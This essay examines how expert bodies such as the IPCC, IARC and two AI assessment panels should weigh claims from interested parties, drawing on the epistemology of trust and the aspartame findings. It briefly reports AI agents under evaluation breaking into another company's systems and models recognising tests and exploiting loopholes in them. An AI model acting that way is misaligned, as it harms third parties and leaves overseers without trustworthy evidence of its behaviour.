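# How expert bodies should weigh stakeholders when assessing AI risk claims

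## Who assesses risk claims and why the source of a claim matters

An assessment body is a group of experts appointed by governments or an international agency to judge what the existing evidence on a question shows, for use by governments and the public. Its members read what others have found, argue about it and publish a judgement, but do little new research for the assessment. Climate science and cancer research have had such bodies for decades. The two main international ones for artificial intelligence (AI) date only from 2023 and 2025.

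Expert bodies have a difficult job because much of the evidence about AI comes from companies with a stake in the answer. One example is the claim that a new chatbot gives an untrained person no real help in making a biological weapon. The company that built the chatbot ran most of the tests, decided which results to publish, and stands to lose sales if the claim is false. Outside experts disagree about what the results mean. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes this situation as normal, with companies largely designing the safety tests used to evaluate them and government experts seeing mostly the test data that developers choose to share. Expert bodies therefore have to decide whom to believe and how much. Four of them have worked out rules for this, and the rules differ considerably.

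### The four bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science of climate change, its social and economic effects, and the possible responses. Scientists in three working groups write the reports, mostly alongside their ordinary jobs, but the "Panel" itself consists of 195 governments. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes how governments take part in everything except the writing. They approve the outline of each report, nominate authors, elect the scientists who lead the work, comment on drafts and approve the final products. But only about half of them regularly send anyone to the plenary sessions. The IPCC has completed six rounds of large assessment reports, each with a summary for policymakers, and climate negotiators treat these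 as their accepted base of knowledge.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, has published its Monographs since the early 1970s. Each Monograph assesses whether one or more agents (a chemical, a virus, a type of work, a food) can cause cancer in humans. IARC's staff choose a working group of scientists, who draft the review in advance, meet in Lyon for about a week, and place each agent in one of four groups, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not classifiable". No government approves the result. The classification covers hazard, the capacity of something to cause harm under some circumstances, but not how likely the harm is at a given dose.

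The International AI Safety Report began at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to have a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and drops some of the first edition's subjects, such as privacy and copyright. Neither edition recommends policies. A team of just over 30 people writes the text. Nominees of 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN comment on it but cannot veto it. The United States, home to many of the leading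 developers, is not among the 29.

When the British government presented the 2025 edition, it said that industry and government had no influence over the content. This is best read as meaning that neither decided the final text. Companies did comment on drafts. The reviewers of the 2026 edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the secretariat includes staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

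The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and come from all five UN regional groups. Their mandate is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, about three months after the members first met. The report's disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. The next annual report is due in time for a conference of governments in May 2027. Between annual reports, the members publish shorter briefs. The first, announced in September 2026 under the heading *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined how AI agents under evaluation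 at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By 20 November they had added a second, on what countries need in order to benefit from AI, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises.

Governments have very different amounts of power in these four arrangements. They approve the IPCC's summaries, have no say over IARC classifications, and comment on the International AI Safety Report. They choose the UN panel's members but cannot review or approve its findings. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority when the two are out of balance. In all four, the experts spend most of their time judging evidence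 that others produced.

### Believing what one cannot check

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) examines how people can rationally rely on evidence they do not have. Suppose expert A has good reasons to believe a proposition, and layperson B does not, but B has good reasons to believe that A does. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the proposition is then rational, even if B could not follow A's reasons. But B's reasons are about A, so they do not strengthen the case for the proposition itself. B can ask a third person, C, whether A is reliable, but this only makes the chain longer, and the whole chain is worthless unless someone at the end of it has the evidence.

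Hardwig argues that anyone can study a few questions and decide them without deferring to experts, but nobody can do this for every question. A person who refused ever to rely on experts would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred.

The members of an assessment body are experts, but they can still be in B's position. Hardwig says that B, the layperson, may not have carried out the inquiry, may be unable to carry it out or judge the results, and perhaps cannot even understand them. A professor of machine learning who sits on an AI panel may have the skills B lacks, but still has not carried out the inquiry, because the developer has the model and the professor does not. For example, one way to look for hidden dangerous behaviour is to train a detector on a model's internal activity, and the UN panel notes that outsiders need deeper access to a closed model to check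 such a detector on it. The same professor may be a layperson in every respect on the biological half of the weapons claim.

So the minister relies on the panel, the panel relies on published work, and some of that work relies on what a company's staff saw. AI adds a difficulty that Hardwig had no reason to consider. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, then even an honest engineer who ran the test lacks good evidence, and so does everyone who relies on that engineer.

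Hardwig's advice also gives out when the experts conflict. He says that B should defer, and leaves open to whom. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the problem at this point and asks what could justify a novice in trusting one of two rival experts more than the other. He finds five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
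- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot tell whether their technical premises are true. But the novice can watch how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns against reading too much into a quick and smooth delivery, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have. A panel can remove most of the advantage of a smooth delivery by having the two sides reply to each other in writing. Credentials are also weaker evidence than they look. Established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that those experts already consider fundamental,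 so a credential is partly another case of experts agreeing.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and that novices can use them even though judging whether an expert was right seems to take expertise they lack. A question that is hard at one time can be easy at another. For example, only an astronomer can say today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up.

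Some claims about AI can be checked against outcomes, which gives a panel its best evidence about experts. For example, several systems reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted, and a panel can now easily see whose predictions were closer. Most claims about catastrophe cannot be checked before governments have to act on them, so this evidence is scarcest on the questions where a panel most wants it. A forecaster who predicted the mathematics results well is somewhat more credible on how fast AI will improve, but this says rather less about their judgment on whether people will lose control of it.

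The word "expert" raises the same difficulty. Goldman defines experts, in the strict sense, as people who hold a substantial body of true beliefs about their field and can use it to answer new questions. Hardwig requires only that they have conducted sustained and relevant inquiry. Nobody can yet show who holds the true beliefs about loss of control, so a panel on that subject has to use Hardwig's looser test or a weaker sense that Goldman also allows, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what the leading researchers make of it.

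One worry about the whole list is that using it well takes some expertise. A complete outsider may not be able to tell whether a reply answers an objection or changes the subject. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed, which seems right. But the worry is also a fair argument for having assessment bodies, because their members know enough to apply the tests for people who do not.

### When agreement adds nothing

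Goldman uses probability to show why counting the people on each side can be a poor way to settle a dispute. He uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. The ratio for the pair splits into two parts:

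$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first part is what X's opinion is worth alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so the second part is 1 divided by 1 and Y adds nothing. The second part is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time when H is true and 80% of the time when H is false. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

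Y can meet this condition by having separate evidence, such as another experiment, or by examining X's reasons critically, in a way that might have ended in rejection. To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose an evaluator calls a system safe in 90% of the cases where it is safe and 20% of those where it is not. If one such evaluator calls a system safe, a panel that began at even odds should put the probability that it is safe at 82%. If three do so with fully separate evidence, the probability rises to about 99%. If all three only reran one test that the developer supplied, and so were bound to get the same result, the panel should stay at 82%.

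The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that it is reasonable to treat experts as independent until something shows otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties. When a panel has no evidence either way about AI experts, it seems safer not to assume independence, because the field is young and many of its researchers rely on the same few benchmarks and company documents.

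The two AI bodies, for example, share several people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof of a risk may act too late. The overlap is reasonable, since the supply of suitable people is limited, but a minister who finds the same conclusion in both documents does not have two fully independent assessments. How much the second document adds depends on how free its other authors were to disagree and whether they looked at anything new.

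When experts disagree, a small group whose members are individually reliable and reached their views separately can be more credible than a larger group that follows a few leaders. Goldman, for example, would not advise a novice to side with creationist scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. By the same reasoning, a panel learns little from counting the signatures on rival open letters about AI. Formal methods for combining experts' estimates also have to account for experts relying on one another.

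### Stakeholders and interested parties

Discussions of AI policy often confuse stakeholders with interested parties. It helps to separate the two before asking how far an interest should lower a person's credibility. A stakeholder is anyone affected by an assessment or by the thing it assesses. An interested party is a stakeholder, either a person or an organisation, that gains or loses from what the assessment concludes, whether in money, power, reputation or a cause, and so could gain by swaying the result.

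Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has 7 to 9 million speakers. The UN panel reports that machine translation has translated the word for smallpox as syphilis, and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A Tigrinya-speaking patient has a great deal at stake in an assessment of medical translation and needs it to be correct, whereas a company that sells the translation system needs a favourable one.

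Governments, campaign groups and researchers can be interested parties, as companies can. A government may want both to protect its citizens and to attract investment from AI developers. A campaign group may raise more money when the public is alarmed. Goldman points out that a whole research community can get into the habit of overstating its findings to win funding, and that outsiders will have a hard time noticing. This could apply to people who study the dangers of AI as much as to people who build it.

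A panel that excluded all stakeholders to keep out interested parties would lose evidence. Patients, teachers and translators know things about how a system fails in use that laboratory tests don't record. Goldman counts the absence of certain viewpoints from an expert community as a form of bias, because the community may then never collect some relevant evidence. The IPCC has faced a similar problem for years, and data are still lacking for some of the regions most vulnerable to climate change. The UN panel finds that the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich countries and English-language settings.

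### How much an interest should count

Goldman supports the common-sense view that interested parties deserve less trust by citing a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap does not show how misleading the company-funded work was, because companies may have paid for analyses mainly of their better drugs. To decide how far to discount a favourable result, an assessor would need to know how often companies' analysts reach one when the drug is good value and how often they do so when it is not.

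Those two rates make up a likelihood ratio, so invented numbers can show how the discount works. Suppose a panel starts at even odds that an AI system is safe. The developer calls its systems safe in 95% of the cases where they are safe and in 60% of the cases where they are not, and otherwise warns of danger. When this developer says "safe", the probability of safety becomes 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%, a modest increase from 50%. The table compares this statement with three others, also using invented rates.

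| Who speaks | Statement | How often, if the system is safe | How often, if it is unsafe | The panel's view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | "Safe" | 95% | 60% | 61% likely to be safe |
| Independent evaluator | "Safe" | 90% | 20% | 82% likely to be safe |
| Developer | "Dangerous" | 5% | 40% | 89% likely to be dangerous |
| Developer whose warnings also advertise | "Dangerous" | 20% | 40% | 67% likely to be dangerous |

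The developer's assurance is weak evidence because the developer would probably have given it anyway. Its warning is strong evidence, since a company that hates to issue warnings has probably seen evidence of a risk when it issues one. On these figures, that warning carries as much weight as one from the independent evaluator, who warns in 80% of unsafe cases and 10% of safe ones. Either warning is 8 times as likely in an unsafe case as in a safe one. Expert bodies should therefore discount an interested party's statements when they serve its interest, rather than discount everything it says by a fixed amount.

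The same holds for sources with the opposite interest. A campaign group might warn about 90% of unsafe systems and 60% of safe ones. Its warning would then raise the panel's estimate that a system is unsafe only from 50% to 60%. If the group instead said it had examined the system and found nothing to worry about, the panel's estimate that the system is safe would rise from 50% to 80%.

The last row of the table is especially relevant to AI, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. A developer with this second reason to warn does so in 20% of safe cases instead of 5%, which makes its warning much weaker evidence of danger. The panel's prior belief also matters. If it had started with a 10% chance of danger instead of even odds, a warning from the reluctant developer would raise that to about 47%, while a warning from the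 developer that benefits from the publicity would raise it to about 18%.

Real cases are hard to place in one row or the other. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards cost money and annoy some users, so the admission looks like a statement against interest. But by making it, the companies also told the world that their models were unusually capable. A panel can ask what a company gave up when it issued a warning. A company that merely wants attention will seldom delay a product or give up revenue to get it, so a warning that comes with such a sacrifice belongs nearer the third row than the fourth.

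Nobody has the real rates for any AI developer. Estimating them would require a long list of systems that later proved safe or unsafe, along with what the company had said about each, and no such list exists. This is one reason assessment bodies depend on rules about who may write and who may vote, which work without these rates. It is also a reason to ask for material outsiders can check. This arithmetic applies only to the extent that a panel is taking somebody's word. If a company lets outsiders rerun a test on the same model, the panel can rely on the rerun, and the company's motives matter only for which test it chose to offer.

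## Deciding exactly what claim is being assessed

An assessment body has to settle what question it is answering before it can weigh what anyone says. Experts who seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions. One researcher might call an AI system dangerous, meaning that a criminal could use it to attack a power grid, while another calls it safe, meaning that such an attack is very unlikely as long as only vetted customers have access. Both can be right, and comparing their credentials or funding will not help a minister who thinks they disagree.

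Cancer research has dealt with this confusion for decades. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), which sets out the agency's rules, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. IARC's working groups classify hazards even when the risk looks low, because many people may be exposed at low levels and because the exposure of many populations is unknown. Until 2019, however, the title of the agency's Monographs referred to the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks". IARC replaced "risks" with "hazards" because an advisory group had called for a clearer statement of purpose, according to Samet, Chiu and colleagues in *The IARC Monographs* (2019).

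### How IARC arrives at a group

A working group grades three kinds of evidence separately. Evidence from studies of people is "sufficient" when the studies link the agent to cancer and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that a third factor, such as obesity, goes along with both the exposure and the disease. If a causal explanation is credible but the group can't rule out all three alternatives, the evidence is "limited". If the studies are missing, poor or inconsistent, the evidence is "inadequate".

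Animal evidence is usually "sufficient" if the agent increases tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence concerns how the agent acts in the body. The group looks for ten characteristics that known carcinogens tend to have, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system, and grades this evidence strong, limited or inadequate. It then combines the grades for human, animal and mechanistic evidence.

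| Group | IARC's wording | Evidence that usually leads there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals together with strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells |
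| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else |

An agent can also enter Group 2A because it works in the same way as a class of known or probable carcinogens.

IARC has no group for safe substances. It used to have a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", but merged it into Group 3 in 2019. Samet and colleagues point out that a definite finding of no hazard would need good data on every susceptible population, kind of exposure and cancer, which researchers can almost never get. IARC also reviews an agent only if there is already some reason to suspect it, so the share of agents in the upper groups doesn't show how common carcinogens are. An AI body that examines only alarming capabilities should expect its findings to be skewed in the same way.

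The groups rank the strength of the evidence, which can be unrelated to the size of the danger. Suppose that agent A raises the rate of a very rare cancer from 1 to 10 people in a million, and that many large studies have found this. Agent B may double the rate of a common cancer from 5% to 10%, but the only evidence is a few weak studies. A belongs in Group 1 and B in Group 2B. Yet A causes 9 extra cases per million people exposed, while B, if the suspicion is correct, causes 50,000.

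Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, gives a real example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC and JEFCA summary on aspartame*. IARC moved the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane from Group 3 up to Group 2A in 2021 because better evidence had appeared. By then the risk to the public had fallen a long way, because a treaty to protect the ozone layer had led industry to stop most production. Similarly, 2 Minute Medicine's *IARC classifies cannabis smoking as probably carcinogenic to humans* (2026) reports that cannabis smoking is now in Group 2A, but readers can't work out from the group how much one joint a week changes a smoker's risk of cancer.

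### Two findings on aspartame

Manufacturers have used the artificial sweetener aspartame in diet drinks, chewing gum and some medicines since the 1980s. In July 2023, IARC and the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which the World Health Organization (WHO) runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, published findings about it on the same day. According to their *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, IARC placed aspartame in Group 2B, while JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The acceptable daily intake is the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk to health.

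IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* reports that IARC's 25 experts found only three studies that could test for a link with liver cancer, all of which used artificially sweetened drinks as a stand-in for aspartame. All three found a positive association, either overall or in important subgroups. But Tom Sanders, a nutritionist and former consultant on aspartame, told the Science Media Centre that people who are obese or diabetic drink more diet drinks and also get more liver disease. IARC's experts could not rule out this kind of explanation, so they graded the human evidence as limited.

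Three animal studies had found extra tumours in rats and mice. In two of them, exposure began before birth, and the analysis did not account for which pups came from the same litter. Pups in a litter share genes and may respond alike, so counting each one as a separate result can produce a false positive. The animal evidence was therefore limited too, as was the mechanistic evidence. The limited evidence in humans was the only qualifying item, which is enough for Group 2B. A minority of the experts considered the animal evidence sufficient, which would have given aspartame a second qualifying item and put it in Group 2A.

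JECFA's limit is easy to turn into drinks. For an adult who weighs 70 kg:

$$40 \text{ mg/kg} \times 70 \text{ kg} = 2{,}800 \text{ mg a day}$$

A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, so the adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans every day to exceed the 2,800 mg limit, assuming no aspartame from other food. A 20 kg child would reach their limit with about three or four cans. McConway notes that JECFA's high estimates of actual daily consumption were 12 mg/kg for adults and 20 mg/kg for children, or 30% and 50% of the limit.

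The two findings are compatible. IARC found some evidence, well short of convincing, that aspartame can cause cancer in some circumstances. JECFA found no convincing evidence that it harms people who consume less than 40 mg/kg a day. If aspartame caused cancer only above, say, 100 mg/kg a day, IARC would have been right to suspect it and JECFA right to leave the limit alone. If aspartame never causes cancer, JECFA is still right, and IARC's "possibly" was a fair description of the evidence in 2023. IARC put coffee in the same group, 2B, in 1990 and moved it to Group 3 in 2016 after better studies.

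The difference in questions explains only part of the disagreement. IARC's experts saw limited evidence of a mechanism, while JECFA saw none. JECFA stressed that the gut completely breaks aspartame down into substances that ordinary foods also release. The FDA, the US food and drug regulator, went further and rejected the classification itself, citing "significant shortcomings" in the studies behind it. The FDA and IARC gave different answers to the same question, so separating hazard from risk does not resolve their disagreement.

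Many people still saw a contradiction. FoodNavigator-USA headlined its story *A house divided* (2023). Nestle (2023), who writes on the politics of food, sympathised with readers who found the pair of findings "crazy-making", and complained that the news had come out by leak and press release before anyone could review the research. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the Science Media Centre that IARC's reports were "getting a bit farcical". Mary Schubauer-Berigan of IARC had to explain at a press conference that the agency's finding was more a call for research than a statement of a known hazard (Becker's Hospital Review, *WHO warns of sweetener that may cause cancer*).

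Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in food safety on social media*, studied 1,863 posts about aspartame on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Posts that focused on ranges, probabilities and safe thresholds got fewer likes and shares, unless the writer added a personal story or advice on what to do. The intake limit, which was the most useful fact for diet cola drinkers, was therefore the kind of information people were less inclined to share.

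Spiegelhalter has a point, because a hazard label alone gives a consumer nothing to act on. But somebody has to identify hazards before anyone can estimate their risks, and McConway observes that for many of the agents IARC classifies, possibly most, no international body exists to estimate the risks. He could not remember another case in which IARC had coordinated its finding with a risk assessment. An AI panel does not have to separate the two tasks. When it reports that a system can do something dangerous, it can include its estimate of the risk in the same paragraph, or say there that no estimate exists.

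### Four questions about an AI system

Assessing AI requires a finer distinction than the one between hazard and risk, because a system such as an AI agent that looks after a company's computers may be able to do something yet hardly ever do it.

| Question | For this agent | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Can it delete the company's backups? | Tests that push the system as far as it will go |
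| What does it tend to do? | How often does it delete files that nobody asked it to delete? | Records of many ordinary tasks |
| Where do people deploy it? | Which companies use it, with what permissions, and who checks its work? | Sales and usage data, much of it held by the developer |
| How likely and how severe is the harm then? | How often do companies lose data for good? | Incident reports and estimates |

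Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent wrongly deletes a file in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A laboratory that gives it 50 tasks a day will see this about once every 200 days and will restore the file from a copy. If companies together give it a million tasks a day, it will wrongly delete 100 files a day on average, and if 1 in 100 of those can't be recovered, about one file a day will be lost permanently. The agent's abilities and behavior are the same in both places. A researcher at the laboratory and an insurer of the companies could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the agent is "safe".

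Unlike aspartame, which was the same molecule in 1985 as in 2023, an AI system's abilities change when its developer refines it, connects it to new tools or lets it use more computing power per answer. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A statement of what "AI agents" can do therefore goes out of date within months. When testers search for a dangerous ability and don't find it, the result is also closer to a Group 3 classification than to a finding that the system is safe, because they may not have found the right way to bring the ability out.

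### Who gains from which question

Interested parties in the aspartame case understood that the choice of question mattered well before there was any answer. In August 2022 the US government wrote to WHO to object to the plan for two reviews. According to FDA's *Letter Exchange Involving Aspartame*, the government argued that JECFA was better suited to the job because it considers every kind of toxic effect and advises the body that sets international food standards. In the letter, as Common Dreams quotes it, the government wrote that a review by both "would be detrimental to the scientific process and should not occur". The industry took a similar view. In its *Response to World Health Organization Reviews of Aspartame*, the International Sweeteners Association objected that Group 2B takes no account of intake or actual risk.

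On the other side, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a campaign group, had advised against aspartame since 2005. According to its *Is it safe to consume aspartame*, it had urged IARC for years to take up the subject. Each side favoured the question more likely to produce the answer it wanted, but each also had respectable reasons, which is why this kind of influence is hard to object to. JECFA's review did cover more effects, as the Americans said, but that doesn't mean nobody should ask the narrower question. WHO let both reviews go ahead, and three JECFA members sat in on IARC's meeting as observers. Campaigners' later allegations about JECFA members' industry ties bear on how far to trust JECFA's answer, but its question was fair either way.

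A lot of money can depend on whether a body assesses hazard or risk. Fisher (2026), in *U.S. govt denounces WHO agency whose work fuels lawsuits*, notes that trial lawyers often use IARC's work, and the lawsuits over the weedkiller glyphosate are the best-known example. A hazard finding helps a lawyer who has to show that a product can cause cancer, while the manufacturer would rather talk about risk at normal doses. In June 2026 the US health department complained, in HHS's *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans*, that IARC's findings "often blur the line between hazard and true risk". IARC's written rules distinguish the two very clearly. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of IARC's labels, because most people who read "probably carcinogenic" will think it describes their own chances of getting cancer.

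An AI developer will prefer that an expert panel ask whether its model has caused serious harm in normal use with the safeguards on, while a campaigner will prefer that it ask whether a skilled tester could ever get dangerous help from the model with the safeguards off. The truthful answers may well be "no" and "yes", and each side can then quote the panel in its favour. The panel can prevent much of this by settling its questions before the results are in, publishing its reasons for choosing them, and answering both questions.

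### Setting the scope

Choosing which subjects to assess works the same way on a larger scale. If no body assesses a harm, there will be no finding about it, and busy readers may take that as reassurance.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only eight "emerging risks", from cyberattacks and biological weapons to effects on jobs and human autonomy. It dropped bias and environmental damage, among other subjects. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and because other assessments, including the UN panel's, would cover the broader concerns.

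Both reasons are sensible, but the second depends on the UN panel doing its part. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, find that the panel also emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the everyday harms of existing systems much more thinly. If they are right, neither body has covered some subjects adequately. They add that the panel's emphases mirror the research interests of some of its best-known members. They object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so a reader cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who sat on the panel. They don't question these members' integrity. The critics work on responsible AI and would presumably like their own subjects ranked higher, but a published method would help readers whatever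 their priorities, so the critics' interest is a weak reason to dismiss their complaint.

| Body | Who sets the outer limits | Who picks the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its member governments | Governments, when they approve the outline of each report |
| IARC | Its own rules, which fix the question for every agent | IARC, mostly from a list that outside experts recommend |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments, through the mandate from the 2023 summit | The chair and the writing team |
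| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | Unclear, according to its critics |

IARC keeps the best record of its choices about what to evaluate. About every five years it convenes an advisory group, which considers nominations from scientists, government agencies and, since 2003, the public, and publishes its reasons. IARC and JECFA trace the aspartame review to the 2019 group, which gave the sweetener high priority because of new evidence in humans and animals. The published lists can include disagreements about what belongs on them. A minority of one recent group thought that IARC should not evaluate obesity because it does not reach the body from outside.

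AI bodies could adopt open nominations and published reasons fairly easily. A five-year cycle would be far too slow for them, so they would need to routinely add urgent subjects that are not on the list, which IARC does only in special cases. The IPCC's practice of having governments approve the outline suits disputed AI questions less well. Governments that have approved an outline are more likely to use the report, but approval also gives a government that hosts large developers an early chance to keep an awkward subject out.

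### A test for a well-posed claim

Once a subject is on the list, the panel still has to turn it into a claim that evidence could disprove. A usable claim specifies the system, the harm, the conditions, the date and the threshold. The claim that a new chatbot gives an untrained person no real help in making a biological weapon specifies hardly any of these.

Assessors have to replace "a new chatbot" with a particular version and state whether its safeguards are on or off. They also need a measurable stand-in for the harm, since nobody can run the real experiment. One candidate is success at harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills. The conditions might be that people with no laboratory training work for eight weeks, half of them with the chatbot and half with only a search engine. The claim should be dated to the end of the trial, because a later version may do better.

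The threshold matters most when the parties have a stake in the answer. If 20% of people complete the tasks with a search engine and 26% do with the chatbot, the developer can say that a difference of six percentage points is no real help. A campaigner can say, accurately, that the chatbot raised the success rate by 30% (6 is 30% of 20). If the panel had announced beforehand that it would count ten points or more as real help, it could report that the measured difference was below that threshold, and how sure it is, given the number of people in the trial. That finding would cover only what the chatbot can do. The chance of an actual attack depends on how many people would try, and is a separate claim that needs its own date and threshold.

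When a claim is about future systems, such as the claim that people will lose control of AI, the panel cannot name a version. It can instead describe the systems by what they can do, and state the year by which the harm would happen and what event would count as that harm. It can then ask people on each side what result would change their minds. If they name quite different results, they are probably still arguing about two claims.

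## Choosing the experts and dividing the roles

Once the claim to be assessed is settled, someone has to choose the people who will judge it and decide what each of them may do. A person's role matters as much as who they are. For example, an AI company's employee can shape what every reader believes about the company's tests by writing the chapter on them, but mostly supplies facts when answering a panel's questions for an afternoon.

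| Body | Who puts names forward | Who chooses | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau | The Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect | Lead authors, with help from contributing authors |
| IARC | IARC's staff, who search the literature, and the public | IARC's staff | The working group |
| International AI Safety Report | The secretariat advises the Chair | The Chair | A team of just over 30 |
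| UN panel | Anyone could apply, and governments could nominate | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints | The 40 members |

### How the IPCC builds its author teams

A British scientist who wants to write for the IPCC applies to an official in the energy department, who decides whether to nominate them, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*. Observer organisations, which are outside bodies that the IPCC admits to its sessions, can also nominate people. They include campaign groups and trade associations. The Bureau makes the final choice and can pick people nobody nominated if it knows their published work. Lead authors can then recruit contributing authors for particular topics without a nomination.

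Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the Bureau should aim for author teams that reflect the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views. Each team should also include at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more, mix newcomers with veterans, and balance men and women. The Bureau must then report to governments on how far it met these aims. A separate rule requires lead authors to describe in the text any competing view that has significant scientific support, along with the arguments for it. The IPCC needs both rules because a varied team can still write up only the majority's view, and a uniform team will probably describe opposing views badly.

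*Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in practice, based on more than 200 interviews and observation of twelve authors' meetings over five years. The sixth assessment had 723 unpaid authors, usually 10 to 15 to a chapter. They are mixed on the theory of a "balance of bias", which holds that a group with many different leanings is more objective than any one of its members. But the researchers found that some authors habitually gave way in discussion while others expected them to, and that many had to argue in their second or third language. One coordinating author complained that some people in the chapter "did zero work", and that contributing authors, who don't attend the main meetings, had done more than some of the lead authors.

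A varied list of names can make a chapter seem to reflect more views than it does. An AI panel with members from dozens of countries should expect the same problem. It could ask every member for written comments before each discussion, so that the most fluent speakers don't settle the matter early, and it could publish who drafted each part.

### Five roles at an IARC meeting

Under the rules that IARC (2019) set out in its *Preamble*, everyone at a Monographs meeting has one of five roles.

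| Role | Can they write? | Can they join the discussion? | Can they take part in the evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | Only about exposure | Yes | No |
| Representative of a health agency | No | When the chair allows it | No |
| Observer | No | When the chair allows it | No |
| IARC staff | When the group needs it | Yes | Only to explain the rules |

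IARC chooses working group members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and also considers the diversity of their scientific views. Only these members can chair a meeting. An invited specialist is an expert with a relevant conflict whose knowledge the group can't easily do without, such as a chemist who works for the manufacturer of the product under review. The chemist can describe how people come into contact with the product and answer questions about anything else, but has no part in deciding whether it causes cancer.

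Observers must have scientific credentials, and IARC tries to balance the interests they represent. Its guidelines for observers, updated in March 2026, bar them from speaking during the evaluation, sitting with the experts at lunch or buying anyone a drink. These rules are fussy, but the meeting lasts about eight days, and a friendly lobbyist could influence the experts over that many lunches.

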